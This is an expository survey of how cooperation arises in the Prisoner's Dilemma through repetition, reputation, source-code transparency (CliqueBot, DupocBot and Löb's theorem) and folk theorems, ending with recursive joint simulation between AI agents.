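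The dues must be just large enough to make a new name unattractive. Suppose each player has a 0.1 chance of leaving after each round. A veteran who defects on another veteran gains 1 at once. If she stays, she returns in the next round as a newcomer. She then has a 0.9 chance of meeting a veteran, and loses 2 if the veteran defects on her. As a veteran, she would also have had a 0.1 chance of meeting a newcomer and gaining 1 if she defected. If veterans defect on newcomers with probability p, starting over lowers her expected payoff in that round by 1.9p. Because she has only a 0.9 chance of staying, her expected loss is 0.9 × 1.9p, which reaches 1 when p is about 0.58. Veterans also defect on honest newcomers, so the average payoff falls from 1 a round to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick proved that when players sometimes make mistakes, no equilibrium in a large population does significantly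 better.

An entry fee would replace the dues, but a fee large enough to deter rich players from changing names may keep poor ones out. Friedman and Resnick prefer a trusted intermediary that gives each person a single permanent pseudonym for each community. Using cryptographic blind signatures, the intermediary can certify the pseudonym without learning which one it is. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto a letter the signer never reads. A player can then commit to one reputation without revealing who she is. In *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet*, Brennan and Pettit (2004) argue that the desire for esteem disciplines people online even when they use pseudonyms, although they accept that changing names weakens the effect.

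### Past acts and the rule behind them

Even an accurate record under a permanent name contains only what a player has done, and players with identical records may follow different rules. In Nowak and Sigmund's simpler model, everyone starts with a good image, so a defector looks like anyone else until she first refuses to help. When everyone is helping, discriminators and unconditional helpers have the same records, though only discriminators would turn a defector away. Buyers cannot tell from 2,000 positive ratings whether a seller would stay honest if she were about to close her account.

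Source code shows how a player will decide. Someone who reads a discriminator's program can see that it would refuse a defector, even if it has never met one. A newcomer whose program others could read would not need to build a reputation first, provided they were sure that this program would make her decisions. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) calls full transparency rare in the real world and partial transparency common. It proves that, given a suitable measure of similarity, two agents can reach the same cooperative outcomes as under full transparency if each sees only a single number for how similar their policies are. That number is as brief as an eBay score, but it describes how the agents will decide in the present game, while an eBay score describes how a seller treated other people.

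## The case for mutual transparency

If others can see how a player will decide, cooperation with her should not depend on her having a track record or future interactions to lose. David Gauthier made this argument about people's characters, and economists and computer scientists made it about programs, for which they could prove theorems.

### The constrained maximiser

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier asked what kind of chooser a self-interested person would do best to be. A straightforward maximiser takes whichever action pays best at the moment, so she defects in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. A constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone she can see to be another constrained maximiser, and defects against everyone else. Wärneryd (2009), in *Observable Strategies*, sets out the choice between these two dispositions as a game of its own. With the standard payoffs it looks like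 this:

| | Column constrained | Column straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| Row constrained | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Row straightforward | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs of 5 and 0 have disappeared, because a constrained maximiser recognises a straightforward one and defects too. Being constrained gets Row 3 instead of 1 if Column is also constrained, and Row gets 1 either way if Column is not. Gauthier concluded that a rational person would choose, "on utility maximizing grounds, not to make further choices on those grounds". He also worked out how reliably people must recognise each other's dispositions for this conclusion to hold when recognition is imperfect.

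The argument runs into trouble when the time comes to act. Suppose Column can see that Row is a constrained maximiser, and he moves first and cooperates. Row can now get 3 by cooperating or 5 by defecting, and her disposition has already secured his cooperation. MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, argues that the reasoning that led her to acquire the disposition now favours dropping it. Column can foresee this, so the disposition reassures him only if Row will not drop it.

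MacIntosh considers what could make the disposition to cooperate last. It might be a fixed mechanism, like a reflex or a compulsion planted by a hypnotist. Row will then cooperate, but only because she has rationally arranged to behave irrationally later, a possibility Derek Parfit also raised against arguments of this kind. Or it might be a new preference for cooperating with like-minded people. With the standard payoffs, satisfying that preference would have to be worth more than 2 points to her for cooperating with a cooperator to beat the 5 she could get by defecting. But then cooperating is what she most wants to do, and nothing constrains her. MacIntosh thinks the second reading fits Gauthier better, although Gauthier repeatedly describes the disposition as a restraint on the pursuit of one's own interest.

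Wärneryd objects that the table leaves out most of the possible dispositions. Someone could cooperate with both types, or could cooperate with straightforward maximisers and defect against constrained ones. That makes four dispositions, and the original two must now be extended to cover the two new ones. With four types to respond to, there are 16 possible rules, and with 16 types there are 65,536. No list of dispositions can be complete, because one can always define another that treats each type on the list in the opposite way to how that type treats itself. This new disposition differs from every type on the list in how it treats that type. Wärneryd concludes that no game can let players see each other's strategies perfectly and also let them use every logically possible strategy.

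### Programs as dispositions

Computer programs avoid both difficulties. A program that plays on Row's behalf is literally a fixed mechanism, so nobody needs to show that it acts voluntarily or rationally. Only Row has to be rational, and her only choice is which program to submit.

Programs also form a definite set of options. Someone could write a program that does the opposite of whatever its opponent would do against itself. But when this program meets its own copy, it has to work out its own action before choosing the opposite, so it never finishes. The contradiction in Wärneryd's argument therefore doesn't arise. Oesterheld allows games either to admit only programs certain to finish or to assign a default action, such as defection, to programs that never do.

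Economists reached this idea at about the same time as Gauthier reached his. In the 1980s, Binmore, who explains most human cooperation by repetition, considered players modelled as Turing machines (idealised computers) that exchange complete descriptions of themselves, encoded as numbers, before play. He still regarded cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. But R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates with its own copy and never with a defector. Ariel Rubinstein, in *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998), and Tennenholtz, in 2004, also described such a program and proved folk theorems for these games. All four works use essentially the program now called CliqueBot.

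CliqueBot has to compare its opponent's code with its own, but it can't simply contain a complete quotation of its own text, because that quotation would have to contain another, and so on without end. Programmers solve this by storing a template once and using it twice, as instructions to carry out and as text to copy. Another solution is to give each program both source codes as input.

### CliqueBot and its deviations

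Suppose Column has submitted CliqueBot. Row can submit any program at all, but only three things can happen:

| Row's program | CliqueBot's action | Row's action | Row's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of CliqueBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 |
| Any other text, if it defects against CliqueBot | Defect | Defect | 1 |
| Any other text, if it cooperates with CliqueBot | Defect | Cooperate | 0 |

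A program that randomises between the two actions gets between 0 and 1. Row can get 5 only if CliqueBot cooperates while her own program defects, but CliqueBot cooperates only with a program that cooperates back. Her best choice is therefore an exact copy of CliqueBot. The same holds for Column, so two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium in which both players get 3 from a single play.

Row does not need to think about which rival programs exist, because CliqueBot defects against all of them. But Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that CliqueBot also defects against a version of itself that differs only by a comment, a note to human readers that the computer ignores. Two versions in different programming languages defect against each other too. If Row and Column each pick at random from n equally good ways of writing CliqueBot,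 their programs match one time in n and each player gets 1 + 2/n on average. With ten versions that is 1.2, hardly better than the 1 each gets from mutual defection. Players who want to rely on CliqueBot must agree on the exact text beforehand, so strangers cannot submit it and expect to cooperate.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of CliqueBots to a war between incompatible cliques. A designer could give a CliqueBot a list of other acceptable program texts, but she would have to do all the reasoning about those texts herself, and the CliqueBot would still defect against any program she did not think of.

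Wärneryd shows that players can cooperate without recognising copies of their own strategy. In one of his examples, players see only which of two classes an opponent's strategy belongs to. One class contains the strategies that cooperate with members of that class, including unconditional cooperation. Cooperating with this class and defecting against the other is an equilibrium. He writes that a player needs "information about what the opponent plans to do against a cooperator".

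The obvious way for a program to predict its opponent's move is to run the opponent's code. But if both programs do this, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and neither finishes. Oesterheld's simulation-based programs avoid this loop by occasionally cooperating without running the opponent's code. A program can also avoid it by proving something about the opponent's code instead.

### DupocBot

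DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft that such a program cooperates with itself. Barasz and colleagues published the result and called the program FairBot. Their version searches through proofs of any length, so no real computer could run it. Critch limited the search to proofs of at most k characters.

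The proofs use a fixed set of axioms, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. These axioms can describe programs because one can encode any program as a number. In the version in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022), the program checks every string of up to k characters, in alphabetical order, to see whether it is a valid proof.

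DupocBot's limit on proof length, k characters, matters even against the simplest opponents. A program that always cooperates will cooperate with DupocBot, and this is easy to prove, but not in ten characters. DupocBot therefore defects when k is 10, but finds the proof and cooperates when k is a billion, or about 200,000 pages. Against a program that always defects, DupocBot defects whatever the limit, because the statement it is trying to prove is false.

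The harder case is DupocBot against its own copy, where both programs cooperate, provided k is large enough. They might seem bound to defect, because each cooperates only if it proves that the other will, and neither has any instruction to go first. Both searches would then run to the limit and find nothing. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none at first gave the right answer with a valid argument for it.

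Both copies of DupocBot are trying to prove the sentence "DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot" (A). From the code alone, one can prove that if A has a proof within the limit, then A is true, because both copies would find that proof and cooperate. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if it can be proved from the axioms that a sentence is true whenever it has a proof, then the sentence itself can be proved from them. So A has a proof, both copies find it, and both cooperate.

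Löb's theorem cannot be used to prove just any sentence, because for most sentences the axioms cannot establish that if the sentence has a proof, it is true. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about numbers. Mathematicians believe that if it has a proof then it is true, but only because they trust the axioms, and the axioms cannot prove their own reliability. If the axioms could prove this conditional, Löb's theorem would give a proof of the hypothesis even if it were false. For DupocBot, the conditional follows from the program's instructions, which are to cooperate when it finds a proof, so it doesn't depend on trust in the axioms.

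Löb's own argument uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then A". Suppose L has a proof. Checking that proof establishes that L has a proof, and combining this fact with L gives a proof of A. A proof of A makes both programs cooperate, so A is true. Therefore, if L has a proof, then A. That conditional is L itself, so this reasoning proves L. Since L has a proof, A follows.

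Critch showed that the argument still works when every proof has to fit within a limit, k. One general proof covers all large values of k, and adapting it to a particular k mostly means writing that number out, which takes only 30 binary digits for a limit of a billion. The proof's length therefore grows roughly with the number of digits in k, far more slowly than k itself, so the proof fits once k is large enough. With Löb's argument, the proof doesn't have to retrace the other copy's search step by step, which would make it too long. The intuition that both programs will defect rests on the assumption that a proof must retrace that search.

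Mutual defection would also be consistent with the programs' code, but they cooperate because cooperation is the action that requires a proof. Critch and colleagues describe the reverse case, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Although CupodBot sounds more generous, two CupodBots defect against each other for large k. A proof that they both defect would make them defect, so by the same reasoning such a proof exists.

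### Exploiting DupocBot

DupocBot never gets 0 if its axioms prove only true statements, because it cooperates only when it has found a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. This argument does not depend on Löb's theorem or on a large proof-search limit. A limit that is too small makes DupocBot defect where it might have cooperated, but never makes it cooperate with a defector.

Two DupocBots with a large enough limit are therefore in equilibrium. If Row switches to a program that defects, DupocBot defects too and she gets 1. If she switches to one that cooperates, she gets 3 if DupocBot finds the proof and 0 if it doesn't. Neither switch gets her more than the 3 she already had.

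Critch imagines two DupocBots on computers in separate rooms, which print their answers at the same moment. Neither printout can affect the other, but one machine still could not print "defect" and collect the higher payoff. A program that printed "defect" in this situation would not be DupocBot, so the other machine would have read different code, found no proof of cooperation, and defected too. In Gauthier's story, Row can reconsider after Column has cooperated, but DupocBot has no such opportunity because its code already fixes what it will do.

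DupocBot can cooperate with programs whose source code differs from its own. Critch proved that any two programs cooperate if each always cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, as long as both search far enough and allow longer proofs for longer opponents. The programs can have different search limits and different authors. Barasz and colleagues add that they can use different axioms, provided these have enough in common. Oesterheld showed that DupocBot also cooperates with three other programs that different researchers had designed for the same purpose, including his own, which uses simulation. CliqueBot and any of these four programs defect against each other.

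Barasz and colleagues faulted DupocBot for cooperating with programs that always cooperate, since it gets 3 where it could safely get 5. Their alternative, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. Without limits on proof length, PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with DupocBot and exploits unconditional cooperators. With limits, the required proof may be too long to find, because it must show that the opponent's own search for a proof would fail against a defector. Duclaux and colleagues found that when all the programs share one limit, whether PrudentBot cooperates with itself or with DupocBot depends on an unsolved problem in logic. Oesterheld's results set the limits aside for simplicity, so those about PrudentBot do not yet apply to programs that could run.

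### Proofs checked by computer

Arguments like these are easy to get wrong, and in 2026 Duclaux and colleagues wrote the theory out in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A. M. Berns had already done this for the programs of Barasz and colleagues, which rely on proofs of unlimited length. The new version covers programs that limit proof length. It confirms that DupocBot cooperates with itself for all large enough k and that no program exploits it at any k.

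It runs to about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents. The computer checks each proof regardless of who wrote it, so this does not weaken the result. A reader still has to trust the ten definitions that matter and the underlying logic library. About 96,000 of the lines prove a single fact, that the axioms can confirm any proof of a given length with another proof that is not too much longer. Critch and colleagues had assumed a stronger version of this.

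The exercise also corrected a claim by Critch and colleagues about a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. They had said that this program would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, but it defects against everyone once its proof-search limit is large enough. If the program found a proof of that implication, it would defect, and the implication would then be true because in logic an implication with a false first half counts as true. Löb's theorem therefore guarantees that such a proof exists.

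Duclaux and colleagues also solved the open problem of what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program produces the other, so the two must take opposite actions. Since nobody can exploit DupocBot, it must defect while CupodBot cooperates, and it gets a payoff of 5.

Nobody has worked out how large k has to be. The proofs show only that a threshold exists, and Levine lists finding an explicit one as an open problem. Nobody could run the search as described either, because with a hundred possible characters there are more than 10^2000 strings of up to 1,000 characters. Duclaux and colleagues therefore prove what the programs do instead of running them. Critch and colleagues expect their results to hold for practical software that searches for proofs more cleverly, which seems plausible, but they have not shown it.

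### Without a future, patience or a record

The case for transparency is that it lets players cooperate without the prospect of future rounds, on which cooperation otherwise depends. Critch stresses that his programs cooperate in a game with no further rounds and no reputation to earn. Even when δ = 0, so that only one round matters, a player facing DupocBot should cooperate, since she gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

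The players also don't need to be patient. Because the response comes in the same round, even a player who cares only about that round has reason to submit a DupocBot.

Mutual transparency also allows cooperation without a record of past behavior. Two DupocBots cooperate although neither has any information about the other's history. DupocBot examines its opponent's code and ignores the name, so a cheat gains nothing by changing names, and an owner with a bad history can still cooperate by submitting a program that does.

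CliqueBot makes a weaker case for mutual transparency than it seems to, because two owners must first settle on the same program text, which takes some earlier contact or a published standard. DupocBot makes a stronger case because its owners need only write programs that meet Critch's condition.

Critch calls access to the other player's source code "an extreme scenario for two humans, but trivial for computer systems". Even between computer systems, though, Row would get 5 if she could let Column's program read her DupocBot and then replace it with a program that always defects. Column, expecting this, would do best to submit a program that defects.

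## The two folk theorems compared

Grim trigger and DupocBot can both support steady cooperation, with a payoff of 3 for each player. Repetition and transparency can also support many other outcomes, some of them very unequal, and the theorems that describe the full range look almost the same for both. Game theorists call such results folk theorems because the first one was well known in the field before anyone published it.

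### Repeated games

Skyrms (2022), in *The Social Contract, the Game of Life*, traces the idea to John Nash, whose comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment already contain a grim trigger strategy. James Friedman published a general version in 1971. He proved that for any feasible payoffs that give every player more than some Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game does, the repeated game has an equilibrium with those payoffs if δ is high enough.

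In the proof, the players follow a sequence of actions that averages out to the target payoffs. If anyone departs from the sequence, they all play the one-shot equilibrium from then on. Departing can earn a player at most a fixed amount M in that round. In an average round afterwards she loses L, the difference between her target payoff and her equilibrium payoff, and these losses are worth about δL/(1 − δ) in total. That total grows without limit as δ approaches 1, so it eventually exceeds M. For steady cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, M and L are both 2, which gives the threshold of 1/2 again. The players need not repeat the same game or share a discount factor, provided that the later losses always exceed the immediate gain from departing.

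Friedman's threat is to return to a one-shot equilibrium. In some games the other players can punish a defector more harshly, which can sustain more outcomes. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than their minmax payoff, rather than more than their equilibrium payoff, subject to an extra condition when there are more than two players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the two theorems cover the same outcomes, because the equilibrium payoff and the minmax payoff are both 1.

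### Programs and other commitments

Tennenholtz proved the corresponding theorem for programs. If the players independently choose mixtures of actions that give each player at least their minmax payoff, then some program equilibrium of the one-shot game has exactly those payoffs.

All the players submit the same program, whose text contains a table of mixtures. For each player, the table lists her part in the target and her part in holding each of the other players to the minmax payoff. Each player's copy of the program uses her entries in the table. It compares the submitted texts with its own in order, starting with player 1's. If it finds a mismatch, it plays its part in punishing the first player whose text differs, and otherwise it plays its part in the target. A player who submits anything else gets at most her minmax payoff, so she cannot gain. CliqueBot is the special case with two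 players, mutual cooperation as the target and defection as the punishment.

In a two-player game, no program equilibrium gives a player less than her minmax payoff, because she can always submit a program that ignores her opponent and plays a mixed strategy that guarantees her that much. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that always defects guarantees her a payoff of 1.

In *A commitment folk theorem* (2010), Kalai, Kalai and colleagues extended the result from programs to commitment devices in general. In one of their examples, a divorcing couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma and can hire lawyers. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, and flexible lawyers cooperate with each other but are aggressive towards everyone else. Whatever the other spouse does, hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any alternative, and if both spouses hire one, they cooperate.

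Conditional commitments can contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, the advertisements cannot both be true. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by letting a device respond to the other player's device but not to the action that device produces. Each advertisement must then name a price for every advertisement the competitor might place. They proved that for any finite two-player game, a single set of devices can reach every feasible payoff pair that gives each player at least their minmax payoff. Players can also decline to commit and play the original game.

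The proofs for repeated games and for programs have matching parts:

| | Repeated game | Program game |
|---|---|---|
| What a player responds to | The other player's past actions | The other player's source code |
| When punishment arrives | In later rounds | In the same play |
| What makes it a deterrent | Patience (δ) | Detection (d) |
| Who carries it out | The player, if still willing | The program, as written |

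Tennenholtz's theorem has no condition on patience because comparing texts catches every deviation, so d is 1. A program equilibrium can therefore also hold a player to exactly her minmax payoff, since she gains nothing by deviating. Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem requires that she get more, because a player in a repeated game usually gains something in the round when she deviates and must have something to lose later.

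### An uneven target

Row and Column can reach the payoff pair (4, 1.5) in either kind of game. If they play repeatedly, they can both cooperate in odd rounds, and in even rounds Row can defect while Column cooperates. Row then averages 4 a round and Column 1.5. If either player departs from this pattern, both defect forever.

Column gets 0 in the even rounds, so he might seem most likely to defect then. If he does, he gets 1 in that round and every later one, worth 1/(1 − δ). If he keeps cooperating in even rounds, he gets 0, 3, 0, 3 and so on, worth 3δ/(1 − δ²), which is at least as much when δ is 1/2 or more.

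The odd rounds are harder to sustain. If Column cooperates, he gets 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, worth 3/(1 − δ²). If he defects, he gets 5 at once and 1 in each later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

4δ² − δ − 2 ≥ 0,

which requires a δ of at least about 0.84. Column is most tempted when Row is cooperating, because his defection then earns the most and the next round would have brought him nothing anyway. Row, who does well out of the arrangement, needs a δ of only about 0.37.

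Even then the payoffs are only approximately 4 for Row and 1.5 for Column. At δ = 0.85, Row's discounted average is 3.92 and Column's is 1.62, because Column's good round comes first. These averages approach 4 and 1.5 as δ approaches 1.

Suppose both players in a program game submit the same program. If the two submitted texts match, it cooperates for Column, and for Row it tosses a coin, cooperating on heads and defecting on tails. If the texts differ, it defects. Row expects 4 and Column expects 1.5, and either would get at most 1 by submitting something else, so Column agrees to this even at δ = 0.

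Column gets either 3 or 0 from that single play, never 1.5. The program equilibrium requires only that he prefer the arrangement before the coin lands. In the repeated game he can reconsider in every round, including when the arrangement looks worst to him, so δ has to be as high as 0.84.

### The common threshold

Inspection may be less reliable than a comparison of texts. Suppose it reveals a player who is about to defect with probability d, and the other player then defects too. Suppose also that it never accuses a cooperator, although real inspections can raise false alarms. A cooperator gets R. A defector gets P if inspection catches her and T if it doesn't. Cooperating is at least as good when

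R ≥ (1 − d)T + dP, or d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

This is the grim-trigger condition with d in place of δ. In a repeated game, the first round carries a share 1 − δ of the total weight and the later rounds together carry δ. A defector therefore gets T with weight 1 − δ and P with weight δ. Under inspection she gets T with probability 1 − d and P with probability d. The inequality is the same because a player who maximises her expected total treats these weights and probabilities alike. With the standard payoffs, d must be at least 1/2.

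The two deterrents can also work together. Suppose inspection takes place in every round and both players also use grim trigger. A defector gets T only in the first round, and only if inspection misses her, so T has a weight of (1 − δ)(1 − d). Neither player gains by defecting if this weight is at most (R − P)/(T − P), which is 1/2 here. If δ and d are both 0.3, neither deterrent is enough alone, but together they reduce the weight to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the players can cooperate.

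Unequal targets need better detection, just as they need more patience. For the pair (4, 1.5), Column gets 1.5 by going along with the programs' arrangement. If he submits a program that defects, he expects 3 against Row's coin toss when inspection misses it and gets 1 when inspection catches it. Going along is at least as good when 1.5 ≥ 3(1 − d) + d, so d must be at least 0.75 for Column, but only 0.25 for Row.

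The threshold for d also matches the one for reputation. In Nowak and Sigmund's game, a cooperator gives up c and the other player gains b, so T is b, R is b − c and P is 0. This means d must be at least c/b, the same ratio as for δ and for the chance that a later partner knows one's record. In each case a defector saves c and loses b with some weight or probability, so she does better to cooperate if that weight or probability exceeds c/b. The standard payoffs don't fit this pattern, because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector.

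### Willingness to punish

The thresholds match only if players carry out the threatened punishment. Mutual defection is an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so players who expect it have no reason to back out, whereas other punishments hurt the punisher.

Suppose each player has a third option, sabotage. A player who sabotages always gets −1, and a player who doesn't gets 0 against a saboteur. Defecting always earns more than sabotaging, so mutual defection is still the only Nash equilibrium of a single play, but each player's minmax payoff falls from 1 to 0.

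Column's threat to sabotage Row forever if she ever defects is not credible, because he would get −1 in every round when he could get at least 0 by defecting. A shorter punishment can be credible. After any departure, both players sabotage for one round and then return to cooperation, and if either of them fails to sabotage, the punishment round starts again. A player who defects on a cooperator gains 2 at once but gets −1 instead of 3 in the next round, so cooperating is at least as good if 4δ ≥ 2. A player who refuses to sabotage gets 0 instead of −1 but postpones the return to cooperation, and so gets −1 instead of 3 in the next round. Sabotaging is at least as good if 4δ ≥ 1. If δ is at least 1/2, both players cooperate and would also carry out the punishment.

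An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if the players' strategies are best replies to each other after every possible history, including histories in which someone has deviated. Friedman's equilibria have this property automatically. Skyrms notes that Fudenberg and Maskin needed more complicated strategies, which reward the punishers, to make equilibria with minmax threats subgame-perfect.

Programs need no such arrangement. Column can submit a program that sabotages Row unless her program's text matches its own. Sabotage would leave him 2 points worse off than mutual defection, but he doesn't have to be willing to carry it out at the time, because the program runs as he wrote it. A program equilibrium requires only that neither owner can gain by submitting a different program, so Column's loss from sabotage doesn't matter if the sabotage never happens.

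Harsher penalties also make more one-sided outcomes possible. The shared text could have Column always defect and Row cooperate half the time, which gives Row 0.5 and Column 3. Row would do better to refuse if the penalty for refusing were mutual defection, but if the penalty is sabotage, refusing gives her at most 0. Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem also allows this outcome between very patient players, provided they reward each other for punishing.

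Harsh threats are harmful when programs fail to match by accident. Two CliqueBots that differ only by a comment leave their owners with 1 each, but if the penalty were sabotage, the owners would get −1 each. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call the equilibria in Tennenholtz's proof "very brittle" and study programs that run their opponents rather than compare source code, so that two programs that act alike receive the same treatment.

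### Ways of mixing payoffs

Most feasible payoff pairs lie between those of the game's individual outcomes, so players must mix outcomes to reach them. In repeated play, they can alternate between outcomes or use a public coin toss before each round to choose one. For the target (4, 1.5), the coin toss lowers the required δ from 0.84 to 0.8.

Tennenholtz's programs randomise separately, which is enough to reach every feasible pair in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs. It is not enough in a game that Kalai and colleagues describe, where two players can each fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If one fights and the other relinquishes, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both relinquish, each gets 0. Fighting dominates relinquishing, and the minmax payoff is 2. If the players took turns being the only one to fight, each would average 5. If they randomise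 separately, they sometimes both fight or both relinquish. When each relinquishes with probability p, each expects 2 + 6p − 8p², which is at most 3.125.

Kalai and colleagues close this gap with a lottery that neither player can rig. Each player's device names a target and contains a number between 0 and 1. If the targets agree, the devices add the two numbers, drop the whole part, and use the result to select an outcome. In this game, a result below 0.5 could mean that Row fights and Column relinquishes, and any other result could mean the reverse. If Column picks his number at random, every result is equally likely whatever number Row picks, so she cannot bias the lottery. Each player's expected payoff from a single play is then 5.

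Punishments may also have to be random, since a defector may be able to counter either of two punishments if she knows which is coming. A Tennenholtz program can randomize because its code reveals only the probabilities. The devices of Kalai and colleagues each contain a definite fallback action, which the owner picks at random beforehand, so Kalai and colleagues exclude any device that could read the fallback and respond to it. In a repeated game, the difficulty is that players see a punisher's action but not whether she chose it at random. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that the folk theorem still holds in that case.

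### More than two players

A group may be unable to punish one member without punishing everyone. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and all of them get 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, so each player's minmax payoff is 0.

Repetition can never push the players' average payoff below 1/4, however patient they are, if their strategies must be best replies after every history. When three players choose independently, at least two of them choose the same action with probability at least 1/2. The third can choose that action too and expect at least 1/4 in that round. If v is the lowest average payoff in any such equilibrium, then v ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δv, so v ≥ 1/4.

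The punishers in this game always get the same payoff as the player they are punishing, so any reward for them also rewards her. Fudenberg and Maskin's extra condition for three or more players excludes such cases. Roughly, the feasible payoffs must vary independently, so that the players can reward punishers without rewarding the defector.

Tennenholtz's programs can sustain a payoff of 0 here. The shared text assigns heads to two players and tails to the third, and if one player's text differs, the other two choose opposite sides. Nobody can gain by submitting another program, even though all three would be better off if they matched. His theorem needs no extra condition for larger groups, since the programs punish without players needing a reward. But it relies on comparing texts, and Oesterheld notes that DupocBot and the other programs that can recognise differently written partners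 are not enough to prove it for games with any number of players.

Punishers can sometimes do more harm if they coordinate. Suppose a burglar chooses one of two gates, and two guards can stop her only if both are at that gate. If the guards choose independently, they can stop her at most a quarter of the time, but if they toss a shared coin to pick a gate, they stop her half the time. Kalai and colleagues point out that their lotteries extend to larger groups and let the punishers coordinate in this way.

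Block and Levine (2016), in *A folk theorem with codes of conduct and communication*, study players who each commit to a code of conduct that specifies how everyone should behave. Players receive signals about whether others have chosen the same code. Block and Levine prove a folk theorem for any number of players when everyone detects every deviation. In a large group, where nobody can inspect everyone, the theorem still holds if at least two others observe each player and everyone can make public announcements. With only one observer, a cheat could accuse the observer, and the rest would not know whom to punish, whereas two observers would both accuse the cheat. The observers report truthfully because their announcements are part of the code, so a false report would be a detectable deviation.

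### Similarity in place of source code

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* replaces source code with a single number that measures how much two policies differ, which a mediator might supply. In the simplest example, each player submits a threshold and cooperates if the number they see is at or below it. That number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3.

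If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate. Suppose Row lowers hers to 1 − x. The measured difference rises by x while her threshold falls by x, so she defects with probability 2x. Column's threshold hasn't moved, so he defects with probability x. With c = 1 and b = 3, Row saves 2x and loses 3x. In general, she has no reason to lower her threshold if b is at least 2c, or equivalently if c/b is at most 1/2. Column's defections increase half as fast as hers, and this one-half takes the place of d in the threshold for inspection.

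*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* also includes a folk theorem. For any target that gives each player more than the minmax payoff, some measure of difference makes the target an equilibrium outcome. The proof needs only a measure that is 0 if the players submit the two intended policies and 1 otherwise. Each policy plays its part in the target when the measure is 0 and punishes when it is 1. This is Tennenholtz's construction with the comparison done outside the programs. This construction can support (4, 1.5), but only by counting two policies as similar when one defects half the time and the other never does. More natural measures narrow the range of outcomes considerably.

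Players still have to find these equilibria. The researchers trained pairs of neural networks to play a complicated one-shot version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual cooperation pays −1 and mutual defection −5. When the networks took turns learning the best response to each other, they ended in mutual defection in all 26 runs. In 28 other runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. The networks then reached a partly cooperative equilibrium in 26 of these runs, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. Earlier work had found that simple learning has the same difficulty in repeated games and in games between programs.

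*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* argues that the two folk theorems are similar but rest on very different mechanisms. Its example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which players see only whether their actions have matched in every round so far. They can sustain cooperation by cooperating until there is a mismatch and defecting in every round after it. This looks like similarity-based cooperation, but it is grim trigger, because players cooperate to avoid the other player's defection in later rounds.

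The common threshold fits this position. It depends only on how much weight the punished outcome gets, so two quite different mechanisms could share it. The repeated-game folk theorems apply directly to the recursive joint simulation of Kovarik and colleagues, so in that case the connection goes beyond a shared formula.

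## The case that the two are one mechanism

The strongest reason to treat repetition and inspection as one mechanism is Kovarik and colleagues' result on recursive joint simulation. In this setup, the players meet once, collect payoffs once and learn about each other only by watching simulations, yet their incentives are exactly the same as in an infinitely repeated game.

### Why one simulation is not enough

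Suppose Row and Column are AI agents about to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent can be anything from a short script to a large language model, as long as someone can run a copy of it. A device simulates a game between copies of the two agents and shows both agents the result before they choose their own actions. Each might plan to cooperate if the other's copy cooperated.

The plan fails if the copies have no device of their own. Row has just watched a simulation, which the copies never do, so she knows she is real. Nobody will respond to her action, so she defects, and Column does the same. Since the real players will defect whatever they see, the copies gain nothing by cooperating. Kovarik and colleagues compare this to a Prisoner's Dilemma played twice in which only the second play counts.

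### Simulations within simulations

If the copies have the same device, they also watch a simulation before acting, the players in that simulation watch another, and so on. To keep the chain from running forever, each attempt to run a simulation fails with a small probability, say 1 percent. Only the real players' actions determine the payoffs.

In a short run, the device might simulate the real players, simulate the players inside that simulation, and then refuse a third attempt. The innermost pair have nothing to watch and must act at once. The middle pair watch them and then act. The real pair watch both encounters, then act and collect their payoffs. If the device refuses 1 percent of attempts, the real players watch 99 encounters on average.

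No player can tell which level she is on. If Row has watched two encounters, she may be real, or she may be in a simulation where another player will see her action. This makes grim trigger possible. A player using it defects if she has seen any defection and otherwise cooperates, including when she has nothing to watch.

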